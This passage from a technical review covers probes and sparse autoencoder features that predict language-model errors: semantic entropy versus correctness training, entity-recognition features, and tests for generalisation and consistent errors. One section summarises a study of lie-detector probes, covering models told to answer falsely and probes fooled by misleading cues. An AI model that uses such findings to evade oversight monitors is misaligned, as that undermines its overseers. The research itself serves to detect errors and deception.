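The "long" answers were single sentences of about 100 characters, so these results don't cover essays or reports. Sampling ten answers and computing semantic entropy directly takes more compute than using a probe, but it predicted errors better than either kind of probe on unseen tasks.

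### Whether uncertainty is easier to read than correctness

Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations for the lead on unseen tasks. The first is that uncertainty is a property of the model itself, while correctness also depends on outside facts and noisy grading. Uncertainty should therefore be easier to predict from hidden states. In support, they found that probes predicted semantic entropy more accurately than other probes predicted correctness.

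Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions called features. They ran Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on multiple-choice questions and sorted the answers by whether they were right and whether the model was confident. They then compared confident right answers with uncertain right answers to isolate uncertainty, and with confident wrong answers to isolate incorrectness.

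The strongest features linked only to uncertainty differed between the groups by more than six standard deviations. Those linked only to incorrectness differed by less than 0.8, and classifiers using them predicted errors barely better than chance. In Llama, three features linked to both uncertainty and incorrectness predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.787. The entropy of the model's probabilities for the four answer options did slightly better, at 0.805.

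These results fit the first explanation, but part of the contrast comes from how uncertainty was measured. Patel and colleagues measured it from the model's output probabilities, which the model computes directly from its final hidden state, so features in the last layers should track it closely. The incorrectness features were also unstable, with only 7.5% of Llama's staying in that category when the researchers changed the cut-off between confident and uncertain answers. They also tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, so some findings may be due to chance.

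Even if uncertainty is easier to read, the hidden state may contain other useful information. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out that information can be lost between hidden states and token probabilities, and between token probabilities and meanings. In their example, a small Qwen model's sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed on a wrong result, although its hidden state lay near a direction associated with uncertainty. A semantic entropy probe would learn to disregard that signal, because its training label is "low" when the sampled answers agree.

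The first explanation also doesn't fit the results. If correctness were harder to read, correctness probes should have done worse on familiar tasks too, but there the two kinds of probe did about equally well. The results better fit the second explanation, which is that correctness probes pick up clues specific to their training data, such as a subject on which the model often fails. These clues help on similar questions but can mislead on others.

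In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this second explanation. They trained correctness probes on supplied right and wrong answers from TruthfulQA, then tested them on three other datasets. The average AUROC was only 0.39 to 0.66. When they trained on several datasets together and tested on one they had left out, it rose to 0.73 to 0.91 for the five models with at least a billion parameters. For Mistral-7B, it rose from 0.394 to 0.806. Probes could therefore read correctness on new tasks, but the direction learned from TruthfulQA alone didn't carry over.

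This matters for the 2024 comparison because Kossen and colleagues trained each probe in their table on a single dataset. The semantic entropy probes' lead may come partly from single-dataset training hurting the other probes more. A fair test would train both kinds of probe on the same mixture of datasets and compare them on a different dataset, using the model's own answers.

Cho and colleagues also report that probes trained on measures of entropy failed to separate right answers from wrong ones. This is weak evidence against using semantic entropy as a training target, because their data pairs right and wrong answers to the same question. Semantic entropy has only one value per question, so training on it doesn't teach a probe to score those answers differently.

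Uncertainty may not be a single property that carries over to every task, because *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) reports several distinct directions that predict correctness. The paper evaluates these directions by how well they predict correctness, so some may reflect clues specific to a dataset rather than separate kinds of uncertainty. Either way, a probe trained on disagreement about trivia needs testing on the task where a developer plans to use it.

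### Comparisons on later models

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compared the two training targets on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, including Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B. Both probes read the pre-answer state, and all the questions came from datasets used in training. The table gives the average AUROC across the four models. The last column is from a logistic regression that combines the two probes' scores.

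| Questions | Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy probe | Correctness probe | Both probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.745 | 0.801 | 0.824 |
| BioASQ | 0.760 | 0.723 | 0.721 | 0.732 |
| MedicalQA | 0.702 | 0.610 | 0.659 | 0.662 |

Sampling had the highest average on all three sets. The correctness probe beat the semantic entropy probe on TriviaQA and MedicalQA and tied with it on BioASQ. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little. Results also varied by model. On TriviaQA, the correctness probe beat sampling for Qwen3 4B (0.888 to 0.844) but lost to it for Llama 3.2 3B (0.813 to 0.884).

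Combining the two probes almost matched sampling on TriviaQA, without generating any extra answers. Adding the correctness probe to sampled entropy was less reliable. It raised the average AUROC to 0.839 on TriviaQA but lowered it to 0.744 on BioASQ and 0.691 on MedicalQA. One likely reason is that Phillips and colleagues fitted the combination on the same questions they used to fit the correctness probe, which may have given that probe too much weight.

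A detector may not need hidden states to transfer well. Vathul and colleagues measured Llama-3.2-1B's uncertainty about each token as it generated an answer, then trained a small neural network on these sequences of up to 64 values. The network did about as well as semantic entropy and correctness probes on familiar questions, and much better than both on unseen datasets. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the correctness probes because they read only the last layer, whereas in the 2024 study the best layers for correctness were in the middle of some models. The network also needs graded answers for training.

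*Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to predict, before the main model answers, the whole distribution of meanings its sampled answers would have. This keeps more of the information from sampling than a high-or-low label does. The distribution's entropy measures uncertainty about the question, and the probability it gives to a particular meaning scores an individual answer. On TriviaQA and MMLU, the method was competitive with sampling at predicting errors.

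### Choosing the training target

Semantic entropy is the better training target when questions are plentiful but reliable answers are scarce. For example, a hospital might have 5,000 past queries but no doctors free to grade the model's replies. The hospital could sample ten short answers to each query and train a probe on how much they disagree, so the training would cover the questions staff actually ask.

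The hospital would still need some graded answers. The probe estimates the probability that a question has high entropy, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that the answer has an 80% chance of being wrong. A few hundred graded answers would be enough to check the ranking and roughly calibrate the scores. They would also show whether the model often gives the same wrong answer every time it is sampled, an error that neither sampling nor a probe trained on it is designed to catch.

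Correctness is the more natural training target if a developer already has thousands of graded answers to the kinds of question the deployed model will get. It is what the user wants to know, and in the 2026 comparison, probes trained on it did at least as well on average as probes trained on entropy. The case for entropy is stronger when the only graded answers come from one narrow dataset and the deployed model will get many other kinds of question. A single entropy label suits long replies poorly, and probes trained to flag individual entities predicted errors much better than semantic entropy did.

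The developer can also train the entropy probe on all the available questions and the correctness probe on the graded ones, then combine their scores. To decide how much weight each score gets, the developer can set aside some of the graded answers.

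## Features for known and unknown entities

Researchers train a correctness or semantic entropy probe to predict a property they have chosen in advance. They can also break the hidden state into parts and then work out what each part responds to. Some parts track whether the model recognises the person, place or work that a question is about.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

To rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few features, a sparse autoencoder first computes an activation for every feature i, which measures how strongly that feature is present:

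aᵢ = eᵢ·h + cᵢ if this sum is above a threshold θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

Here h is the hidden state, eᵢ a list of weights and cᵢ a bias, so each activation starts out as the same kind of weighted sum that a probe computes. The network then rebuilds the hidden state by multiplying each feature's direction dᵢ by its activation and adding up the results, together with a constant b:

ĥ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

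Training looks for weights and directions that lower this cost:

cost = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term penalises an inaccurate copy of the hidden state, and the second penalises the use of many features. Suppose the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the hidden state is (3, 3). The network could add 3 × (1, 0) and 3 × (0, 1), but 3 × (1, 1) gives the same result with one feature instead of two, so the second term is smaller. Real autoencoders have far more directions. *HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used autoencoders that turn the 3,584 numbers in a hidden state of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, into 131,072 features. About 30 of them are active for a typical token.

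Training an autoencoder takes a lot of text but no marks of right or wrong. Labels come in afterwards, when researchers search the features for one that matches a property they care about. They can inspect a candidate by reading the passages where it is most active. They can also test it by steering, which means adding its direction to the hidden state while the model runs:

h_new = h + α × d

The number α sets the strength of the steering. If the feature is involved in declining to answer, steering should change how often the model declines. Researchers can also steer with a probe's weights, but those weights partly serve to cancel noise, whereas the autoencoder uses a feature's direction to rebuild the state.

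### Finding features for names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for features that separate names a model can recall facts about from names it can't. They took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had two Gemma 2 models complete sentences about facts such as the players' birthplaces, the films' directors, the cities' populations and the songs' albums. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and unknown if it got all of them wrong. They dropped entities that fell in between. They acknowledge that some labels will be wrong, since a model can guess a song's genre, or know a player but not the few facts they asked for.

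They then read the hidden state at the last token of each name, using published autoencoders for every layer, and gave each feature a separation score:

"unknown" score = (share of unknown names where it is active) − (share of known names where it is active)

A feature's "unknown" score for players is the share of unknown players on which it is active minus the share of known ones. If a feature is active on 80% of the unknown players and 10% of the known ones, its "unknown" score is 0.70. The "known" score is the same difference with the sign reversed. To find features that work for more than one kind of name, Ferrando and colleagues took each feature's lowest score across players, films, cities and songs, and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. They excluded any feature that was active on more than 2% of random tokens.

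In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The chosen "known" feature was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and the chosen "unknown" feature was active on the invented player "Wilson Brown" and the invented film "20 Angry Men".

A harder test used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The table shows how often each feature was active on their titles:

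| Feature | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| "Known" | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |

The differences are in the expected direction, but the "unknown" feature missed almost half of the new songs in both Gemma models. Some titles may have appeared in the training data, for example because an older song has the same name.

The features might also track something simpler, such as how predictable a name's tokens are. Ferrando and colleagues found correlations no higher than 0.067 between each feature's activation and the probability of the current token in ordinary web text. This is weak evidence against that explanation for a feature that is active on only 0.5% of tokens. Even if those tokens were a full standard deviation less predictable than the rest, the correlation would be only about 0.07 if the feature were treated as on or off. The tokens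 where the "unknown" feature was active did tend to be less predictable, so the feature may partly track predictability.

### Steering a model to decline or answer

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, the version Google had not yet trained to hold conversations. The chat version also declines some questions, with replies such as "I don't have access to real-time information". Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version 100 questions about unknown entities and steered it at the end of each entity's name and at the tokens that close the user's message.

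Adding the "unknown" feature made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question. For example, the model declined a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" feature lowered the refusal rate only slightly. In one example, the model declined a question about Wilson Brown without steering but invented an answer when the "known" feature was added. As a control, Ferrando and colleagues steered with ten random features at the same layer and strength. Both the "known" and "unknown" features had smaller effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the "known" feature didn't reduce refusals at all.

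*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) repeated the test with the "unknown" feature on 400 questions about unknown entities. Steering raised the number of questions on which the model withheld an answer from 132 (33%) to 316 (79%). The increase ranged from 42 percentage points for songs to 52 for films. On 13 questions, however, steering led the model to answer where it had previously withheld an answer. The effect therefore replicated for all four kinds of entity, but it was weaker than in the original test, where the model refused almost every question. This may be because the repeat used the lowest steering strength in the published range.

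Steering shows that a direction can change the model's behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on it. The vectors added in these tests were about twice as long as the whole hidden state, and such a large push may have effects that the feature never has in normal use. Removing the feature tests this reliance more directly. When Ferrando and colleagues edited the chat model's weights so that no layer could write along the "unknown" direction, refusals fell sharply. This suggests that the model does use the direction when it declines to answer, although they used random features as a control only for adding a direction, not for removing one.

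### How the features affect the recall of facts

A language model moves information between tokens through attention heads, each of which computes how much to copy from every earlier token. When a prompt names a famous player, heads in the early layers gather the parts of the name at its last token. Later heads then copy facts from there to the end of the prompt, where the model writes its answer. Ferrando and colleagues identified two of these later heads in Gemma 2 2B. For the player Kawhi Leonard, one raised the probability of "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams, and the other raised the probability of "NBA" and "basketball".

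These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the "unknown" feature lowered their attention even for famous names, and steering with the "known" feature raised it for unfamiliar ones. In Gemma 2 2B, the "unknown" feature lowered attention significantly more than nine of ten random features did. In Gemma 2 9B, it lowered attention significantly more than only one of ten did, though the second-best "unknown" feature had a significantly larger effect than nine. The features therefore seem to affect how much the model retrieves about a name as well as whether it declines to answer. It is unclear whether the model declines because it has retrieved too little or because the feature also affects refusals in another way.

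Ferrando and colleagues also asked the model whether it was sure it knew an entity. The model favored "yes" even for unknown entities. Steering shifted the answers in the expected direction, but only slightly for unknown names. A user who asks this question therefore learns less than they could from the hidden state.

### A separate feature for uncertainty

Recognising a name and predicting a wrong answer are different tasks, and Ferrando and colleagues used a different feature for each. For the second task they studied Gemma 2B, an earlier chat model, and kept only the questions it had tried to answer. They read the pre-answer state and compared each feature's activations before right and wrong answers:

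t = (average before right answers − average before wrong answers) / (standard error of the difference)

A t far from zero means the averages differ by much more than chance would explain. The researchers again looked for a feature that worked across entity types, but left out players because the model declined to answer almost all questions about them. The best feature predicted errors on new questions with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it was active in passages about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

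The feature's AUROC is in the same range as that of many pre-answer probes, and readers can see what the feature responds to. However, Ferrando and colleagues didn't train a probe on the same questions, so the result doesn't show how much accuracy a developer would lose by using one readable feature instead of the whole hidden state.

### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how features influence one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a copy of the model in which 30 million features stand in for its neurons. These features resemble those of a sparse autoencoder, but Anthropic trained them to reproduce what the neurons compute. For a given prompt, they could then estimate which features raised or lowered the activation of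 others, and test those estimates by changing the features in the original model.

One prompt was about the sport played by Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Without the chat format, the model completed the sentence with "pickleball". In the chat format, it apologised and replied that it couldn't find a sports figure with that name. Sports features made it more likely to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. The chat format activates this group whatever the question is. Features for unfamiliar names increase that activation, and they also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.

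When asked about Michael Jordan, the model answered "basketball". Features for Jordan activated more general "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group. The model therefore declines by default and answers when recognizing the entity suppresses the refusal.

Experiments that changed these features mostly supported this account. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified".

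#### A familiar name with an unknown fact

The model declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. When asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. Several of the "known" features from the Jordan prompt were active for Karpathy's name, though more weakly, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues turned the "known" features down far enough, the model declined to name a paper by Karpathy too.

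Invented numbers show how such an error can happen. Suppose the chat format gives the "can't answer" features a strength of 3, and the model declines if at least 1 remains. Jordan's name subtracts 4 and Karpathy's subtracts 2.5, so the model answers in both cases. Karpathy's name subtracts the same amount whether the user asks for his profession, which the model can probably give correctly, or for the title of one of his papers, which it can't. The model therefore answers the question about the paper too, with a plausible guess about deep learning.

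#### What the circuit leaves unexplained

Activating the "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt wasn't enough to make the model decline, although the proposed mechanism suggests it might be. Many changes worked only at strengths well above the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their copy of the model is imperfect. It also treats the attention patterns as fixed, so they can't use it to explain why an attention head attends to one name more than another.

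The researchers also chose to present examples where the method had worked, which it did satisfactorily for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. There is no count of how many of the model's errors arise in the way the Karpathy error did. The circuit is still a standard explanation, and *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) cites it when reviewing how models decline to answer because they lack knowledge, as distinct from declining unclear or harmful requests.

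Default refusal depends on training. A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, found no default refusal in the base version of Gemma 2 2B, which was not trained to decline questions.

### Why recognition can't vouch for an answer

The way Ferrando and colleagues sorted their data already leaves a gap between recognising a name and knowing a fact. They asked the model for up to six facts about each film and labelled the film "known" if at least two were correct. A feature that perfectly detected "known" films would therefore still be active on films where the model gets four of six facts wrong.

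*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Bielik models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, in Polish on 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones, as well as similar sets of cities, writers and musicians. Linear probes on the pre-answer state distinguished famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.99 or higher in every model. For athletes, the probes distinguished famous names from obscure real ones equally well, so they weren't just detecting names that looked made up.

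Recognition didn't even require a trained probe. Brzezinka squared each neuron's activation, divided it by the total to get a share pᵢ, and measured how concentrated the activity was:

concentration = p₁² + p₂² + …

With four neurons, the measure is 0.25 for equal shares and 0.52 for shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The better of this measure and a related entropy distinguished famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. Brzezinka still used labels to choose the best layer.

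The smallest model recognised the famous athletes almost perfectly but was rarely reliable about them. A judge model graded five answers from each model about each of the 42 athletes. From the smallest model to the largest, all five answers were correct for 0, 2, 10 and 19 athletes. The judge was harsh and could fail an answer for being cut off. Under a more lenient standard, the numbers rose to 6, 16, 24 and 33. In a typical error, a model correctly identified the footballer Robert Lewandowski but credited him with a world championship he never won.

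When Brzezinka trained probes to separate right from wrong answers about the famous athletes, the AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.93, with no consistent pattern across models or grading standards. With so few athletes, picking the best of dozens of layers can produce a high score by chance. In the comparison of famous and invented names, which had twice as many examples, the same selection reached 0.72 to 0.74 in one of every twenty trials with shuffled labels. Of the Bielik models' 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of which were about obscure or invented people, only two were refusals and one was hedged. This is a small study by one person on one family of models, but it shows that a model can encode familiarity clearly and still answer nearly every question.

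Cheang and colleagues found a similar gap in a larger English sample, using Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each subject was. LLaMA-3-8B got 5% of the answers right in the least viewed of three groups and 52% right in the most viewed. About 14% of its answers in the most viewed group were errors that drew on a strong association with the subject, like placing Obama's birth in Chicago.

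Training a model to decline questions has the same problem. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B to decline questions where it had guessed without any strong association. The trained model declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those where an association had misled it. It also declined 29.5% of the questions the original model had answered correctly, so the training did not help it distinguish misleading associations from true ones.

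The forum post suggests that recognition can accompany false beliefs in other languages too. When prompted in Arabic for the city of the Eiffel Tower, the base version of Gemma 2 2B gave "Dubai" a probability of 31.9%. Adding the features from that prompt to one about an invented tower raised the probability of "Dubai" from 2.8% to 7.5%. The evidence is thin because the post tested only three pairs of names in Arabic and five in English. The features also came from a whole prompt, so they probably include features for Dubai itself as well as any for recognition. In English, removing the 4,697 features specific to the Jordan prompt lowered the probability of "basketball" about as much as removing the same number of random features.

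This makes the signal useful to a deployed system only when it marks a name as unknown. If the "unknown" feature is active on a drug's name, the system has good reason to search for a document or decline to answer before the model writes anything. If the "known" feature is active, the model has encountered the name before, but the dose it gives may still be wrong. The features don't help with questions that contain no name, such as calculations. They also cover only names in the user's question, so names and dates that the model adds in a long reply need a separate check, which token-level probes can provide.

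### Using many features to detect errors

A developer can also combine features instead of relying on one. Chen and colleagues trained HalluSAE, a detector for Gemma 2 9B, on answers that GPT-4o and human reviewers had graded. They looked for features that push the model from the correct token towards the wrong one:

contribution = activation × d·(u_wrong − u_correct)

Here d is the feature's direction, and u_wrong and u_correct are the weights that turn the final hidden state into raw scores for the two tokens. If a feature's direction raises the wrong token's score by 0.5 and the correct token's by 0.1 per unit of activation, an activation of 2 contributes 2 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.8. Chen and colleagues kept the 100 features with the largest average contributions in layers 23 to 35 and fitted a logistic regression to their activations.

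The detector had an AUROC of 0.929 on new questions from HaluEval, the dataset it was trained on, and 0.804 on TriviaQA. The best competing method, a neural network reading six layers of hidden states, had 0.844 on HaluEval and 0.789 on TriviaQA. The lead on TriviaQA is small, and inconsistencies in the paper make it hard to trust. An appendix gives the detector's TriviaQA result as 0.840, and the paper reports both 1,440 and 1,260 training examples. The paper also describes the detector both as scoring a finished answer and as giving a warning before the answer, which are different tasks.

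Even if the numbers are right, they don't show that sparse features work better than full hidden states. The linear probe in the comparison used only layer 35, whereas HalluSAE used thirteen layers. A fair test would give a regularised probe the same layers. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) gives an example of why such details matter. In an earlier comparison, part of the apparent advantage of sparse features disappeared once the probes on full hidden states combined information across tokens more effectively.

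*SynthSAEBench* (2026) tested this on artificial hidden states, where the researchers knew which features were present. Logistic regression probes on the full states detected the features with an average F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best autoencoder. F1 combines the share of true cases a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct, and 1 is perfect. The result makes sense because the probes were trained on labels for these features, while an autoencoder has to find them without labels and loses some information when it rebuilds the state.

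A developer who already has graded answers should therefore start with an ordinary probe. Sparse features can then help explain what the probe has learned. One HalluSAE feature was active when the model wrongly gave the year 1993, and another when it confused pairs of famous people such as Newton and Einstein. If a probe's score depends heavily on features like these, the developer can see which errors it is likely to catch and which kinds to add to the training set.

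## Testing the signal on new subjects and on confident errors

A probe can get a high AUROC on its own test set by tracking subject or familiarity, so a developer should run two more tests before relying on it. The first is to hold out a whole dataset and see whether the probe works on new kinds of questions. The second is to check the probe separately on wrong answers that the model repeats every time.

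### Holding out a whole dataset

A random split puts questions of the same style and subject into both the training and the test set. To test a probe on new kinds of questions, the developer collects graded answers from several datasets, fits the probe on all but one, and tests it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. The developer must choose the layer, regularisation strength and cut-off using only the training datasets, and should report a score below 0.5 without reversing it.

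Each dataset, and each task within it, needs its own AUROC, because the AUROC on pooled data can be higher than on any single task. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) studied RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people marked every claim that the supplied text didn't support. The answers come from three tasks: answering questions from a passage, summarising news, and describing a business from structured data. ReDeEP, a leading detector, scores an answer by how much the model attends to the supplied text and how much its feed-forward layers change its predictions. For LLaMA-2 7B, ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.73 on the whole collection, but 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on business descriptions.

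The pooled figure is higher because the tasks have very different error rates. The published results imply that 123 of the 150 business descriptions in the test set contained a hallucination, compared with 52 of 150 question answers and 51 of 150 summaries. A rule that flags every business description and nothing else would catch 123 of the 226 bad answers (54%) and leave 197 of the 224 good ones unflagged (88%). For a yes-or-no rule, the AUROC is the average of these two shares, or 0.71. ReDeEP's lead over this rule, which does not use the answer, is therefore about 0.02. A probe can easily learn the same rule, since a linear probe on the last layer identified the structured-data prompts without error.

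Dubanowska and colleagues then compared several detectors on familiar and new data. SQuAD, their second dataset, contains questions about Wikipedia passages. The table gives the AUROC for LLaMA-2 7B:

| Detector | Trained and tested on RAGTruth | Trained and tested on SQuAD | Trained on RAGTruth, tested on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.795 | 0.686 | 0.514 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.699 | 0.658 | 0.503 |
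| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.711 | 0.668 | 0.485 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's neural network | 0.749 | not reported | 0.552 |
| ReDeEP (tuned rather than trained) | 0.732 | 0.516 | 0.516 |

On familiar data, the linear probe generally did best. ReDeEP and the random forest both beat it on RAGTruth as a whole with LLaMA-3 8B, but no complex detector was consistently better. On new data, every detector performed close to chance. Probes trained on one of the three RAGTruth tasks and tested on another did similarly poorly.

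The last column probably understates how well the linear probe ranks answers. In most of the linear probe and random forest results, the reported AUROC equals the average of the detector's accuracy on each class. That would happen if the researchers calculated AUROC from yes-or-no predictions instead of the underlying scores. A probe would then score about 0.5 if it still ranked new answers well but its cut-off was in the wrong place for them. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found such a case when they applied a direction learned on trivia questions to questions about cities. However, the neural network also transferred badly, and its results don't show this pattern.

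The definition of "error" also changed between the datasets. In RAGTruth, an answer counts as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the source. In SQuAD, a judge model compared a short answer with a reference. When a probe moves from one dataset to the other, the text, the answer length and the definition of error all change at once. Dubanowska and colleagues accept that detectors for a narrower kind of error might transfer better. They recommend targeting something specific, such as names the model doesn't know, and locating the wrong part of an answer instead of scoring the whole.

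### Cues that accompany the truth

A probe can also fail on new data because it learned a cue that happened to accompany correct answers in training. The clearest evidence comes from lie detection, where many detectors are also linear probes on hidden states and can pick up misleading cues in the same way. The tasks differ because a lie detector looks for statements that contradict what the model would normally answer, so the right answer is available to the model. A correctness probe must also catch mistakes the model makes when the right answer isn't available to it.

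In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions, once as an ordinary assistant and once as a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They kept the questions that the assistant answered correctly and the character answered falsely. On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the earlier probes they tested separated the two sets of answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.94.

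In this test, however, the instructions alone revealed which answers were false. When the researchers placed both the true and the false answer after the character's instructions, the score of a probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.90 to 0.33. Two other probes stayed near 0.9.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested what the probes were tracking by writing examples in which truth conflicted with a suspected cue. For instance, they asked for 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets, then compared "(13)", which is right but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. All but one of the earlier probes had an AUROC below 0.4, so they usually ranked the wrong answer higher. The exception scored 0.96 on this test but ranked every pair the wrong way round in another, where a character privately believed something false.

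To fix this, Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new linear probe on simple true and false statements, including examples where the instructions required a false answer. This probe reached 0.976 when both answers followed the character's instructions. It also scored 1.0 on all three tests of misleading cues, though this is less impressive because its training set was designed to remove those cues. Other misleading cues probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, one earlier probe was nearly perfect on all three tests but scored 0.171 on answers given after the character's instructions.

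A developer can do the same for a correctness probe. For example, if right answers in the training set usually follow the requested format, the developer can test the probe on badly formatted right answers and well-formatted wrong ones. If the probe fails, the developer can add some of these answers to the training set.

### Why some probes transfer

Probes do much better on a new task when it resembles the one they were trained on. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained probes on either TriviaQA or SciQ, a set of science questions, and tested them on the other. For errors where the model's answers varied, the AUROC was 0.86 to 0.92 across four models. The subjects differ, but both datasets ask short factual questions, and the researchers graded the answers to both the same way.

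Other transfer results fit this explanation. Directions learned from trivia carried over to questions about cities but not to word problems, and Orgad and colleagues found transfer mostly between tasks that need similar skills. Semantic entropy probes kept their advantage on unseen question sets, though the answers were still no longer than a sentence. Probes for invented entities worked on medical prompts that were not in their training data, but the target was still an unsupported name or number.

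Similar tasks and a narrow definition of error probably both help, but we can't tell from these studies how much each contributes, because the two tend to change together. Separating them would require applying one definition of error to several very different tasks. Until then, a developer should list the tasks on which a probe has passed the held-out test and treat any other kind of query as untested. For instance, a hospital whose probe works on questions about drug doses shouldn't assume it works on discharge summaries.

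### Scoring consistent errors separately

Even on familiar questions, an AUROC averages over errors that are easy to catch and hard to catch. Tan and colleagues separated the two by having the model answer each question it got wrong 15 more times, with moderate randomness. They called an error consistent if all 15 answers had the same meaning as the original, and inconsistent otherwise.

A model can pass this check without being certain. An answer that it gives 90% of the time has about a 21% chance (0.9¹⁵) of appearing in all 15 samples, and one that it gives 99% of the time has about an 86% chance. More samples make the definition stricter, so a developer should choose the number in advance and report it with the result.

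Tan and colleagues tested the common signals on models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. These are the average AUROCs over four models and two datasets:

| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 |
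| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |

The result for semantic entropy follows from the definition, since answers that all mean the same thing have an entropy of zero. The probes did better, so hidden states seem to carry some information about consistent errors that the output doesn't. But the probes had an advantage in the consistent-error test because Tan and colleagues trained them on consistent errors only, whereas an ordinary training set would contain mostly inconsistent ones. They also didn't test how well the question's wording alone predicts errors, so part of the 0.81 may come from recognising topics that the model often gets wrong. The 0.75 on the other dataset is less susceptible to this problem.

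A probe's overall AUROC is the average of its AUROCs on consistent and inconsistent errors, weighted by each group's share of the errors. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.91 on inconsistent errors and 0.60 on consistent ones. If a fifth of the errors are consistent, its overall AUROC is still 0.85. If half are, it drops to about 0.76, even though the probe's AUROC on each kind is unchanged.

Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many consistent errors or slightly more. Consistent errors, the kind that detectors miss, can therefore make up a larger share of a better model's errors.

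To run this test on a finished probe, a developer should compare consistent errors with right answers that are just as consistent. Otherwise the probe can score better just by recognising right answers the model is unsure of. The developer should also report what share of the consistent errors the probe catches at the planned cut-off. If 3% of answers are consistent errors, 2,000 graded questions yield only about 60, and with a measured catch rate of 50%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 37% to 63%. A person should then read those 60 answers, because when a model gives the same answer 16 times and it doesn't match the answer key, the key may be wrong.

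#### Reading a second model

Consistent errors often differ from one model to another. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the question and answer, fitted a probe to its hidden states, and combined the two scores:

combined score = (1 − λ) × (score from the answering model) + λ × (score from the second model)

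With λ chosen on validation data, combining the two models' signals raised the average AUROC on consistent errors from 0.75 to 0.83 for probes trained on the other dataset. In one comparison, using Qwen2.5-7B's answers to SciQ, the model's own hidden states gave 0.825 and those of Llama 3.1 70B gave 0.874. Combining them added only 0.005. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best λ was 1, so the system ignored the answering model's hidden states. Much of the improvement comes from knowledge that the answering model lacks, and an organisation that can run only one small model can't get that improvement this way.

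### Why a learned error can look like knowledge

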